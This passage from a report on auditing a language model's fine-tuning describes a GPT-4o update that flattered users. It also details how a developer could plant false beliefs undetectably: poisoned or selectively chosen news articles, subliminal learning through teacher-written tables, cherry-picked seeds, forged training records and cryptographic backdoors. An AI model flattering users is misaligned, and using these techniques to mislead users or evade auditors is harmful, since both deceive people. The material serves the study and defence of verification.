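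The low overhead also depends on results that nobody has yet demonstrated together. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has done this, presumably meaning with the GPUs' own arithmetic, since VeriLoRA does it with whole numbers for much larger models. They estimate that making training exactly repeatable slows it by 1.6% to 8.2%, based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The slowdown in the ReplayAudit tests was larger, at 13% or more for a model of that size.

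In any case, the design is poorly suited to the news update. The developer could train the model on a single GPU, so there would be no traffic between computers to record. The training specification would also stay secret, and the auditor would see only its hash. Without a further proof about the specification's contents, the auditor could not rule out an instruction to alter a matrix.

Other designers are more cautious about proofs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using computers cut off from any network to check a random sample of recorded work. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative backup, in case they mature and become the better choice.

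### Attested hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected environment that the computer's owner cannot normally read or change. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The program can add hashes of its inputs and outputs to the signed statement, which is called an attestation.

For the news update, the attested program would hash the base model and the articles, train for 2,000 steps and hash the result. The verifier would check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then confirm that the program's hash matches the code the verifier has read and that the final hash matches the released model. The articles could stay encrypted outside the chip. If the hardware works as promised, these checks support the same claims as a full proof of training, without the months of GPU time.

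*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies this idea to the whole process of making a model. The framework combines trusted hardware with public logs to record where datasets and models came from and how each stage changed them. Such a record could show which base model the developer started from and what happened during fine-tuning.

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip and its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by FAR.AI, says the technology requires trust in the hardware's designer and manufacturer, including how they manage the keys. Anyone who extracted a valid key could sign an attestation for a training run that never happened. The report also says current systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so they need enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering.

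This is a serious weakness if the developer owns the computer and can open it. Training in a data centre run by an independent company would be safer, because the developer would need the company's help or a remotely exploitable flaw.

According to the workshop report, current systems are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The news update is hundreds of times smaller, so size is less of an obstacle. Akgül and colleagues found that a protected environment added 3% to 6% to the running time, but they used it mainly for the software that selected batches and recorded the run. Their figure therefore does not measure how much time it would add to protect the training itself.

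A developer that trained on ordinary chips with deterministic settings could later replay the run on attested hardware in an independent data centre and obtain a signed statement that the result matches the released model. The verifier would not have to see the articles.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such chips are a poor basis for agreements between rival states because only a few companies control the designs. They estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. For a dispute about one news update, trusting an established chip maker is more reasonable, since the maker probably has no stake in the outcome.

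### A signature on the model file

A developer can also sign the model file itself by hashing the weights and signing the hash with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Signing takes little compute and works for a model of any size.

Signatures are useful against impostors. If EleutherAI had signed its models, a user who checked for its signature would have noticed that Huynh and Hardouin's lookalike copy of GPT-J lacked one.

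In the running example, the developer that planted the three false answers also signs the release, and its signature is valid whether or not the model contains a hidden edit. If a verifier later finds the false answers, the signature makes it hard for the developer to claim that someone else altered the file. But the signature links the weights only to the developer's name, whereas a proof of training or an attestation links them to a particular base model, dataset and program.

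## When the declared data carry the slant

An exact replay, a proof of training or an attestation can show that the released weights came from the declared articles, but none of them checks the articles' content. This is why the ReplayAudit tests never caught a trainer that openly committed to harmful data. A zero-knowledge proof can even make harmful data harder to find, because it keeps the articles private.

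The developer in the running example could therefore follow its stated procedure exactly and still plant the three false answers. It could mix invented articles about the politician with real ones, or select only real articles that make her look bad. It could also add text that never mentions her but changes how the model answers questions about her.

### Invented articles among real ones

Researchers often plant false facts through training documents, usually to study how false beliefs affect a model's behaviour. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated one of 24 false claims as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on up to 40,000 documents per claim. The model usually began to favour the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Plausible invented events, such as a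 golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, were easier to implant than claims that contradict basic science.

The model kept most of these false beliefs when a prompt warned it about false training data, and also during a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Facts planted with AlphaEdit, which alters the weights directly, did much worse on nearly every test. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 models on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per model. Those models resisted challenges better than models that received the false fact in the prompt, and their scores on three benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's.

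At about 500 tokens per document, the range that Slocum and colleagues found is 1 to 5 million tokens, or 1,250 to 6,250 articles of the length in the running example. The 200 false articles contain only 160,000 tokens, so by this measure they would probably be too few. But Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model accepted a detailed story, and a developer who wants only three short answers may need less data. The range is also coarse, because they tried only four dataset sizes. More articles would be cheap to produce, since generating 40,000 documents cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

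Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to name well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and each version instilled the claims in the model about equally well. So an invented article from an unknown website would probably work as well as one that imitates a national newspaper.

Honest articles on other subjects may not dilute the false ones much. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.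 Similarly, when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success.

A trigger phrase is an easy case, though, because it appears nowhere else in the data, so no other document contradicts the poisoned ones. The politician's name appears in many accurate articles, and the base model can already state how she voted on the pension law. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when claims conflict, the one a model adopts depends partly on how often each appears. The effect of the false articles would therefore depend on the number of accurate reports about her, but hardly at all on the number of articles about football. The number of false articles probably matters more than their share of the dataset, but the figure of 250 does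 not apply to false news. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, also warns that the pattern may not hold for more complex behaviours. In a 2023 experiment closer to the running example, which Souly and colleagues cite, Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative.

It also matters how the false articles are spread across training steps. Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because learning the poisoned behaviour takes several separate steps. A single undeclared batch of 50 false articles, which a sampled replay would probably miss, may therefore fail to plant a belief. The 200 declared articles, by contrast, would be spread over about 190 of the 2,000 steps.

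Training on falsehoods can leave side effects. The models that Sutradhar and Roger trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a related effect in an 8-billion-parameter model, where the average gap between the probabilities that its activations assigned to true and to false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on ordinary maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so a smaller gap is weak evidence of false training data. These experiments also used tens of thousands of false documents with no honest news among them, and the effect may be weaker when the false documents are fewer or mixed with honest ones. Model diffing has the same limitation, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation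 Differences* found fainter traces when false documents were fewer or more diluted.

### Real articles, chosen unevenly

A news report can mislead without containing a false sentence. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll about ARD, a public broadcaster. The newspaper reported that only half of the respondents considered ARD's programmes balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it omitted the 19% who thought ARD was conservative.

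A developer can do the same with whole articles. Suppose prosecutors investigated the politician for fraud and then dropped the case. A dataset with 300 reports about the investigation and none about how it ended would contain only accurate articles, but a model trained on it might well answer that she was guilty.

In an early study, *Viable Threat on News Reading* (2020), Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned one small GPT-2 model on 85,664 left-leaning news articles and another on 44,004 right-leaning ones. In a test, 24 readers noticed a slant in the machine-written articles 92% of the time and rated it correctly 63% of the time. The models were continuing the openings of real articles, so some of the slant may have come from those openings.

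More recent work has found that a slant can spread to subjects the training data never mention. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation, but consistently favoured either right-wing or left-wing positions. On other subjects, such as criminal justice, the right-wing answers moved the model 0.19 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and the left-wing answers moved it 0.17 to the left. Its scores on school maths problems changed by no more than one percentage point. Just 62 answers to practical business questions produced about three-quarters of the effect.

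One of their datasets, 50 pieces of sales advice and marketing copy for food supplements, closely resembles selective reporting. Research supported every claim, but the copy emphasised whatever helped to sell the product. After training on this dataset, the model pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

A few hundred slanted articles in the news update would probably have a much smaller effect. Graham and colleagues trained on each small dataset four times, and nothing in it countered its slant. When they added an equal amount of general data, the left-wing model kept about half of its shift, and the right-wing model's shift remained significant in only 2 of 10 subject areas. Gemma-3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, shifted by only 0.04 and 0.09 even without the added data. But a developer who chose all 100,000 articles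 for their leaning would not dilute the slant.

Measuring a slant also requires a fair comparison, because a change in the updated model's political score is not enough to show that the articles were slanted. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. The models' scores on a popular political questionnaire changed about as often after neutral training as after political training. This is consistent with Graham and colleagues, who compared left-wing with right-wing data and found shifts in opposite directions.

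An uneven mix of newspapers is not by itself evidence of a deliberate choice. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of the documents in RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, and right-leaning outlets 0.22%. The list of outlets had 74 on the left and 20 on the right, which may explain part of the gap. A verifier should compare the declared articles with other news datasets from the same period before suspecting a deliberate choice.

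### Text with an effect that readers cannot see

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they prompted one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those lists. The lists never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

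*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The prompt about cats has much the same effect as adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the teacher's activations. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those choices by learning a similar vector, which also makes it prefer cats. In a different model, the same vector would change the choice of numbers differently, so training on the teacher's numbers would do little to make that model prefer cats.

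Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this depends on the two models being related. They trained many small students on number lists and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column shows those students' median rise in the probability of naming that animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
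|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurs between unrelated models, but it is far stronger when both models are the same. The developer of the news update can therefore use a copy of the base model as the teacher. It could fine-tune the copy to be hostile towards the politician, have it write tables of sports results, delete any that mention her and add the rest to the declared data. Nobody who read the tables would find anything wrong. The experiments transferred preferences, such as a favourite animal, so this method seems better suited to a general hostility towards the politician than to a specific claim about who paid for her campaign.

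The developer might not need to generate text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method called Logit-Linear Selection, which scores existing examples by how well they agree with a prompted teacher and keeps the best matches. The examples were pairs of better and worse answers, so it is unclear whether the method would also work for selecting real news articles.

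Hadley and Gultepe (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard audits of training data would miss such a signal. But they found that the gradients from this kind of data, which determine how training changes the weights, correlate with the teacher's steering vector. A verifier who already suspected hostility towards the politician could build a vector for it and look for texts whose gradients match. Unusual number frequencies are another possible clue. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only their frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

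Training text that is easy to read may also have effects that readers wouldn't expect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on false versions of 12 current events, one event at a time. Several of the resulting models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but training on the true versions did not have this effect. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false dataset, though they caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful data.

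The harm was greatest when a model's answers stated that the false event had happened while its activations still favoured the true one. When the examples described a coherent world in which the false event had happened, the model believed it more and gave fewer harmful answers for 11 of the 12 events. A verifier might therefore detect clumsy false training with an ordinary safety test, but invented news articles with a consistent story would be harder to catch this way.

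### Checking the articles

If the developer shares the articles, the verifier can compare each one with the version on the publisher's website. A program can do this for all 100,000 and list those whose text differs or that have no original on the site. Many mismatches will be innocent, because newspapers correct, move and delete articles. A group of mismatches that all concern one politician would be much harder to explain. The verifier also has to check the publishers, since a developer could post invented articles on its own website.

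Comparing the dataset with publishers' archives can also reveal uneven selection. Suppose the archives contain 300 reports that prosecutors were investigating the politician and 250 that they had dropped the case. If the dataset includes 280 of the first group and 3 of the second, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The developer may still have an innocent explanation, such as a data cut-off date between the two events.

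Reading a random sample requires less access, because the developer can reveal only the chosen articles and use its Merkle tree to prove that they belong to the committed dataset. By the 3/*f* rule, the verifier must sample about 1,500 articles to have a 95% chance of including at least one of 200 false ones. At ten minutes of fact-checking per article, checking them would take 250 hours. If the developer needed 2,000 false articles to plant the belief, a sample of 150 would be enough and would take 25 hours to check.

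Sampling is much less useful against uneven selection, because each article looks fine by itself. Automated tools have the same difficulty. *MABPD* (2026) describes a system of several language models that looks for slanted news articles. In a test on 4,121 articles, it missed 341 slanted ones. The researchers examined 100 of these misses and attributed 46 to omission, which is hard to detect without knowing from other sources what was left out.

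A verifier who already suspects that the model gives false answers about the politician can read every article that mentions her. Skimming 3,000 articles at a minute each would take 50 hours. The verifier can also put a few suspicious articles in the base model's prompt and ask about her. Graham and colleagues found that five training examples in a prompt usually showed which direction fine-tuning would move the model, though they often understated the effect on other subjects.

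The developer can also run all these checks and adjust its dataset until it passes. But it has to commit to the articles before the verifier chooses how to examine them. Anthropic argues that this order somewhat favours defenders against data poisoning in general.

### Retraining without the suspect articles

Finding 200 false articles does not prove that they caused the false answers. To test this, the verifier can train the base model again without them and see whether the answers change.

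Suppose the updated model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a court convicted the politician of fraud, and so do all 19 reference models trained on the declared articles. The base model answered correctly, so those articles probably caused the error. To test this, the verifier replaces the 200 suspect articles with real ones of similar length about other politicians, keeping the run at 2,000 steps, and trains five models with different seeds. As a control, the verifier trains five more with the suspect articles left in and 200 other political articles replaced. The table gives invented figures for the probability that the models answer "yes".

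| Training data | Did a court convict the politician of fraud? (false) | Is the new finance minister in office? (true) |
|---|---|---|
| All declared articles, 19 runs | 88–96% | 82–96% |
| Suspect articles replaced, 5 runs | 2–5% | 84–95% |
| Other political articles replaced, 5 runs | 89–95% | 83–95% |

The false answer disappears only when the suspect articles are replaced, and the models still learn about the finance minister. If replacing the articles had no effect, the chance of all five new models scoring below all 19 reference runs would be 1 in 42,504. The ten extra runs take about a day on one chip. The same runs can also test the answers about the pension law and the campaign money.

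If the false answer remains, the verifier may have missed some of the articles that cause it. Suppose the developer spread 500 false articles evenly over two websites, and 250 are enough to plant the belief. Removing either website alone would not change the answer, so the verifier might wrongly clear both. It is safer to first remove all the articles that support the claim, then put the groups back one at a time to see which of them restores the false answer.

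To test for uneven selection, the verifier has to add articles rather than remove them, because the slant comes from articles that are missing. It can add the 247 missing reports that prosecutors dropped the case to the training data, retrain, and check whether the model stops treating the politician as guilty. A control run with 247 other new articles would show whether any extra news has the same effect.

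Retraining works as a test even when nobody can tell from the text what it teaches. If the declared data include tables or summaries written by a language model, the verifier can retrain without them and check whether the hostility towards the politician goes away. It can also train an unrelated model on the full dataset. If the hostility appears in models trained from the base model but not in the unrelated one, subliminal learning is a likely cause. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered text, so this comparison is weaker evidence when the data are ordinary prose.

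These runs can't show why the articles were in the dataset, and newspapers make honest mistakes. But if the 200 articles have no published originals and all accuse the same politician, a mistake is much less likely. The verifier should then ask the developer where it got them.

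## What theory says no test can rule out

Many of the failures described so far occurred because particular tests included too few questions or allowed too large a tolerance. Some limits would remain even with a perfect test. These limits follow from mathematical results that rely on specific assumptions, and a verifier can sometimes design the check so that those assumptions don't hold.

### The most a test of the weights can catch

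Suppose the developer chose its own random seed and the verifier has only the released weights. Honest training could have produced many different sets of weights, some more likely than others. Call this spread *P*, and let *Q* be the spread of weights that would result if the developer also made a certain kind of edit. A test of the finished model is a rule that flags some sets of weights and passes the rest. The total variation distance between the two spreads is the largest difference in probability that any such rule can find:

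$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \, |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Here *A* stands for any collection of possible weights. The distance is 0 if the spreads are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Now let *A* be the weights that the verifier's test flags. Then *P*(*A*) is the chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer, *Q*(*A*) is the chance of catching an edited model, and the two cannot differ by more than the distance:

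$$Q(A) \le P(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the test wrongly flags 5% of honest developers and the distance is 0.1, it can catch at most 15% of edited models, however well it is designed and however much computing power the verifier has. Tests that use only the model's answers face the same limit or a stricter one. With random questions, the distance is at most the chance that the edit affects at least one of them, which is why the verifier needs so many.

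The true limit is often lower. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) calls this kind of bound a "rough constraint" and replaces it with a curve that gives the lowest possible rate of missed cases for each rate of false alarms.

A developer can exploit the spread without altering any weights. It could run the declared training several times with different seeds, release the model whose answers most damage the politician, and not mention the other runs. The table shows how well any test of the released weights could detect this while wrongly flagging 5% of honest developers.

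| Runs the developer chose from | Distance from honest spread | Limit from the formula | Caught by the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 58% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.81 | 86% | 64% |

The best test flags a model that is more damaging than 95% of honestly trained models. The chance that at least one of two honest training runs produces a model that damaging is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

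The false answer about a fraud conviction is a much easier case. In the invented figures used earlier, honest runs gave it a probability of 1% to 5% and the update gave it 94%. If honest training almost never produces such a model, the distance is close to 1 and a nearly perfect test is possible under the formula. The verifier must then find that test among all the questions it could ask.

### No detector for every edit

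Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one test could work against every attack. In their setting, a detector must decide from the trained model whether an attacker replaced part of the training data. They proved that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, every detector does no better than random guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. This is true even if the detector is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean data.

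If the number of possible examples is finite, the dataset has to contain at least roughly the square root of that number. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10³⁶⁰⁰ possible 800-token articles, so the verifier would need a dataset of around 10¹⁸⁰⁰ articles.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it concerns a single detector that must handle every conceivable kind of data and attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific situations. For example, a verifier who looks for damaging claims about public figures is guessing at the developer's aims and may do well if the guess is right, but could miss an edit meant to make a company's products look safer.

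Pichler and colleagues also noticed that researchers had tested almost all existing defences only on models with backdoors, without reporting how often the defences flag clean models. A high detection rate means little without this false positive rate, because a test that flags every model also flags every model with a backdoor.

An attacker can also try to reduce the distance. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses total variation distance to analyse what makes backdoors detectable. Heavy training on inputs that contain a trigger can make a model overestimate how common those inputs are. According to the report, the attacker can best correct this by spreading a small opposite bias across all other inputs, so that no single input stands out.

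### Leaving only one honest result

The limit on testing the weights exists because honest training can produce many different sets of weights. If a public source sets the seed after the developer has committed to the articles, and both sides use deterministic settings on the same type of GPU, honest training has exactly one possible result. The verifier can then catch any edit that changes even one bit of the released model, without ever accusing an honest developer. The edited spread no longer overlaps with the honest one, so the distance is 1 and the formula imposes no limit. Like any replay, this test would still miss falsehoods in the base model or the declared articles.

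The public seed is meant to stop the developer from trying 20 seeds and keeping the worst result. The developer could still abandon a run it didn't like, change one article and commit again, so the verifier should ask for a list of all the developer's commitments.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a different kind of limit, where a test may exist but would take too long to run. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier might, for example, approve or refuse loan applications. Someone with the backdoor's secret key could change any application very slightly and get the classifier to approve it.

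Their result for query access applies to any classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption.

Their result for full access to the weights covers only two simple kinds of model. One is a random Fourier features model, which passes the input through a layer of random weights and trains only what comes after it. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. For these models, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one, even if it has access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. This assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are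 as hard as they appear.

In the full-access result, the developer runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. An exact replay would therefore reproduce the model, and a proof of training would be valid. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest not letting the developer choose the random numbers. The verifier could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

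The news update gives the developer less opportunity to do this. With full fine-tuning, the starting weights come from the public base model, and the seed only decides the order of the articles. LoRA starts from some random values, but the theorem does not cover that kind of training.

The three false answers also differ from these backdoors because anyone who asks an ordinary question about the politician's convictions will see one of them, while the backdoors appear only on inputs that nobody can construct without the key. The theorem therefore doesn't help a developer who wants to mislead ordinary users. But it does mean that no amount of questioning can show that a model has no hidden behaviour of any kind.

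### How far the result extends

The full-access result covers only networks with one hidden layer, while modern models have many. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some deep networks. Its honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart.

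The networks have to meet three conditions: the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The more the first layer compresses, the closer the two spreads become. If the first layer turned a million numbers into 100, the distance between them would be around 0.01, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors in the formula. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then catch only about 6% of backdoored models.

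Language models don't meet these conditions, because developers normally train the first layer along with the rest. The backdoor is also unusual in that it lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. This would not by itself make a model lie about a politician.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features has a weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently construct misleading inputs that work better than the key holder's. The paper also describes a 2024 method that covers a class of language models, but it is far from practical, and even the honest models must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

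*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds a limit on what an attacker can hide through training data. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs trigger a backdoor, and the rule enters training only through the answers attached to poisoned examples. The attack works only if ordinary training can learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can then learn it by repeating the same training, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

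Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as they used more examples, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to recover.

This suggests that a developer who relies on false articles cannot give the edit the protection of a secret key. But the argument does not cover direct changes to the weights or tampering with the random numbers. It also concerns working out the trigger rule rather than detecting the backdoor, since a verifier who already has hundreds of labelled triggers knows that something is wrong.

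### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A verifier may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs. Suppose the program works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and you want 27 + 45. Instead of asking directly, you pick a random number, say 60, and ask for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is 85 modulo 100. You then ask for 87 + 85, which gives 72. Each question looks random, so whoever planted the errors cannot aim them at 27 + 45. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

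Goldwasser and colleagues proved that related methods, which use only a model's answers, work for some prediction tasks. The proofs assume that the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the world, not the model, so a dishonest developer cannot make them false.

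Facts about people don't have this structure. You can't work out whether a court convicted a particular politician from any combination of answers about other politicians, so the method is little help with the news update.

For an update this small, however, the verifier has a cruder way to remove an edit without finding it. The verifier can itself fine-tune the base model on the declared articles and use the result in place of the developer's version. This removes any undeclared batch or hand edit. Only falsehoods in the base model, the articles or the declared training code would remain.

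### Different data, nearly the same weights

A training record can also name the wrong data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that different datasets can lead to nearly the same weights, which they called forgeability. They were studying unlearning, which means making a model forget data that someone has asked a company to delete.

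It is possible because each training step uses only the average of the changes that the texts in a batch call for. Imagine a model with one weight and batches of two articles. If one article would raise the weight by 3 and the other would lower it by 1, the average is a rise of 1. Two articles that would raise it by 2 and by 0 give the same result. A real forger has to match all the weights at once, but only approximately. If θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are recorded weights before and after a step, and *g* is the training rule, the forger needs another batch *B*′ such that

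$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - g(\theta_t, B') \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where ε is the verifier's tolerance.

In the running example, the developer could train on 50 false articles at step 1,000, then search for 50 real ones that would have moved the weights almost as far in the same direction. If it recorded the real articles instead, a replay with a loose tolerance would pass. Thudi and colleagues concluded that no one can prove from the weights alone which data a model did or did not learn from, so an auditor has to examine the procedure that produced the weights.

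*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how to deny that a model trained on a particular example by forging a training record. The method could produce a valid-looking record that omitted the example for at least 98.8% of examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It failed for unusual examples, which had no close substitutes.

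### Why forging is harder than it first looked

Whether a forged record passes depends on how much error the verifier accepts. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors of known forging methods with the rounding differences in honest replays. They used four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the honest differences in two common number formats, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a less precise format. A verifier who sets the tolerance carefully would therefore detect these forgeries.

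Replacing a single example in a batch of 100 was easier. In bfloat16, the forger's error was sometimes no larger than the rounding error in honest training, but at other points in training it was far larger. A developer might therefore put one false article in each of 50 batches. This would also make the false articles more effective if they behave like the poisoned examples Souly and colleagues studied, which worked better when spread out.

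But the easiest examples to replace were those the model already predicted well, because they barely changed the weights. An article that teaches the model something false about the politician has to change the weights, so it should be among the harder examples to replace, at least until the model has learned the claim.

Setting the tolerance is difficult if the verifier lacks the developer's hardware. In one test by Suliman and colleagues, replaying an honest run on a different GPU gave errors 100 times as large as the usual error on the original GPU. A verifier who based the tolerance on that usual error would reject an honest developer. With the same hardware and deterministic settings, the error was zero, so a verifier with that setup could reject any difference.

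A forger would then need a batch that gives exactly the same update. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) provides conditions that a verifier can check at a given step. If they hold, they prove that no other batch from the data could have produced that update. They held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. Baluta, who presented the paper, proposed using such a test in court when artists accuse a company of training on their work. Suliman and colleagues consider the proof too closely tied to existing forging methods, which pick substitutes from a known dataset. They suspect that constructing an exact substitute from scratch is computationally infeasible even for very simple models, but they have not proved it.

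Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable substitutes are. Under certain assumptions about the model, the volume of data points that could replace a given one within an error of ε shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions of the data and *r* counts directions in which the data can vary with little effect on the update. If *d* − *r* is 20, a tolerance ten times as strict makes this bound ten billion times smaller. Someone who samples ordinary data will almost never find a substitute by chance. Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would have to construct strange data, which an auditor could recognise with statistical tests.

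The calculation assumes that data is continuous and that a forger samples at random, but text consists of separate tokens and a forger would search deliberately. For a news model, though, the substitutes also have to read like real articles and, if the verifier checks the archives, be articles that a newspaper published. If a hash of the whole dataset also sets the order of the articles, as Choi and colleagues proposed, swapping in one substitute changes every batch in the record.

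## What deployed models and outside reviews have shown

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The behavior was an accident of training rather than a hidden edit, but the case gives some idea of how well a large developer's own tests detect unwanted changes.

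### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI describes its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Offline evaluations scored the model on maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harms a malicious user could cause. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their ratings and usage. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge whether it felt right.

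The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the model, but some staff testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. No release test measured flattery, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose to rely on the good scores over the impressions of a few testers.

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

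Flattery should be one of the easiest faults to find by sampling. In the models that Prasanna and colleagues studied, two ordinary questions would almost always reveal it. OpenAI's testers and trial users had probably seen plenty of flattering answers, but nobody was scoring the answers for flattery, and some users seem to have enjoyed it. The three false answers about the politician are much harder to catch by sampling.

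It also helped that anyone can recognise flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each asked one question a week, and one question in 100,000 produced a false answer about the politician, 5,000 people a week would receive one, and only those who already knew the truth could notice.

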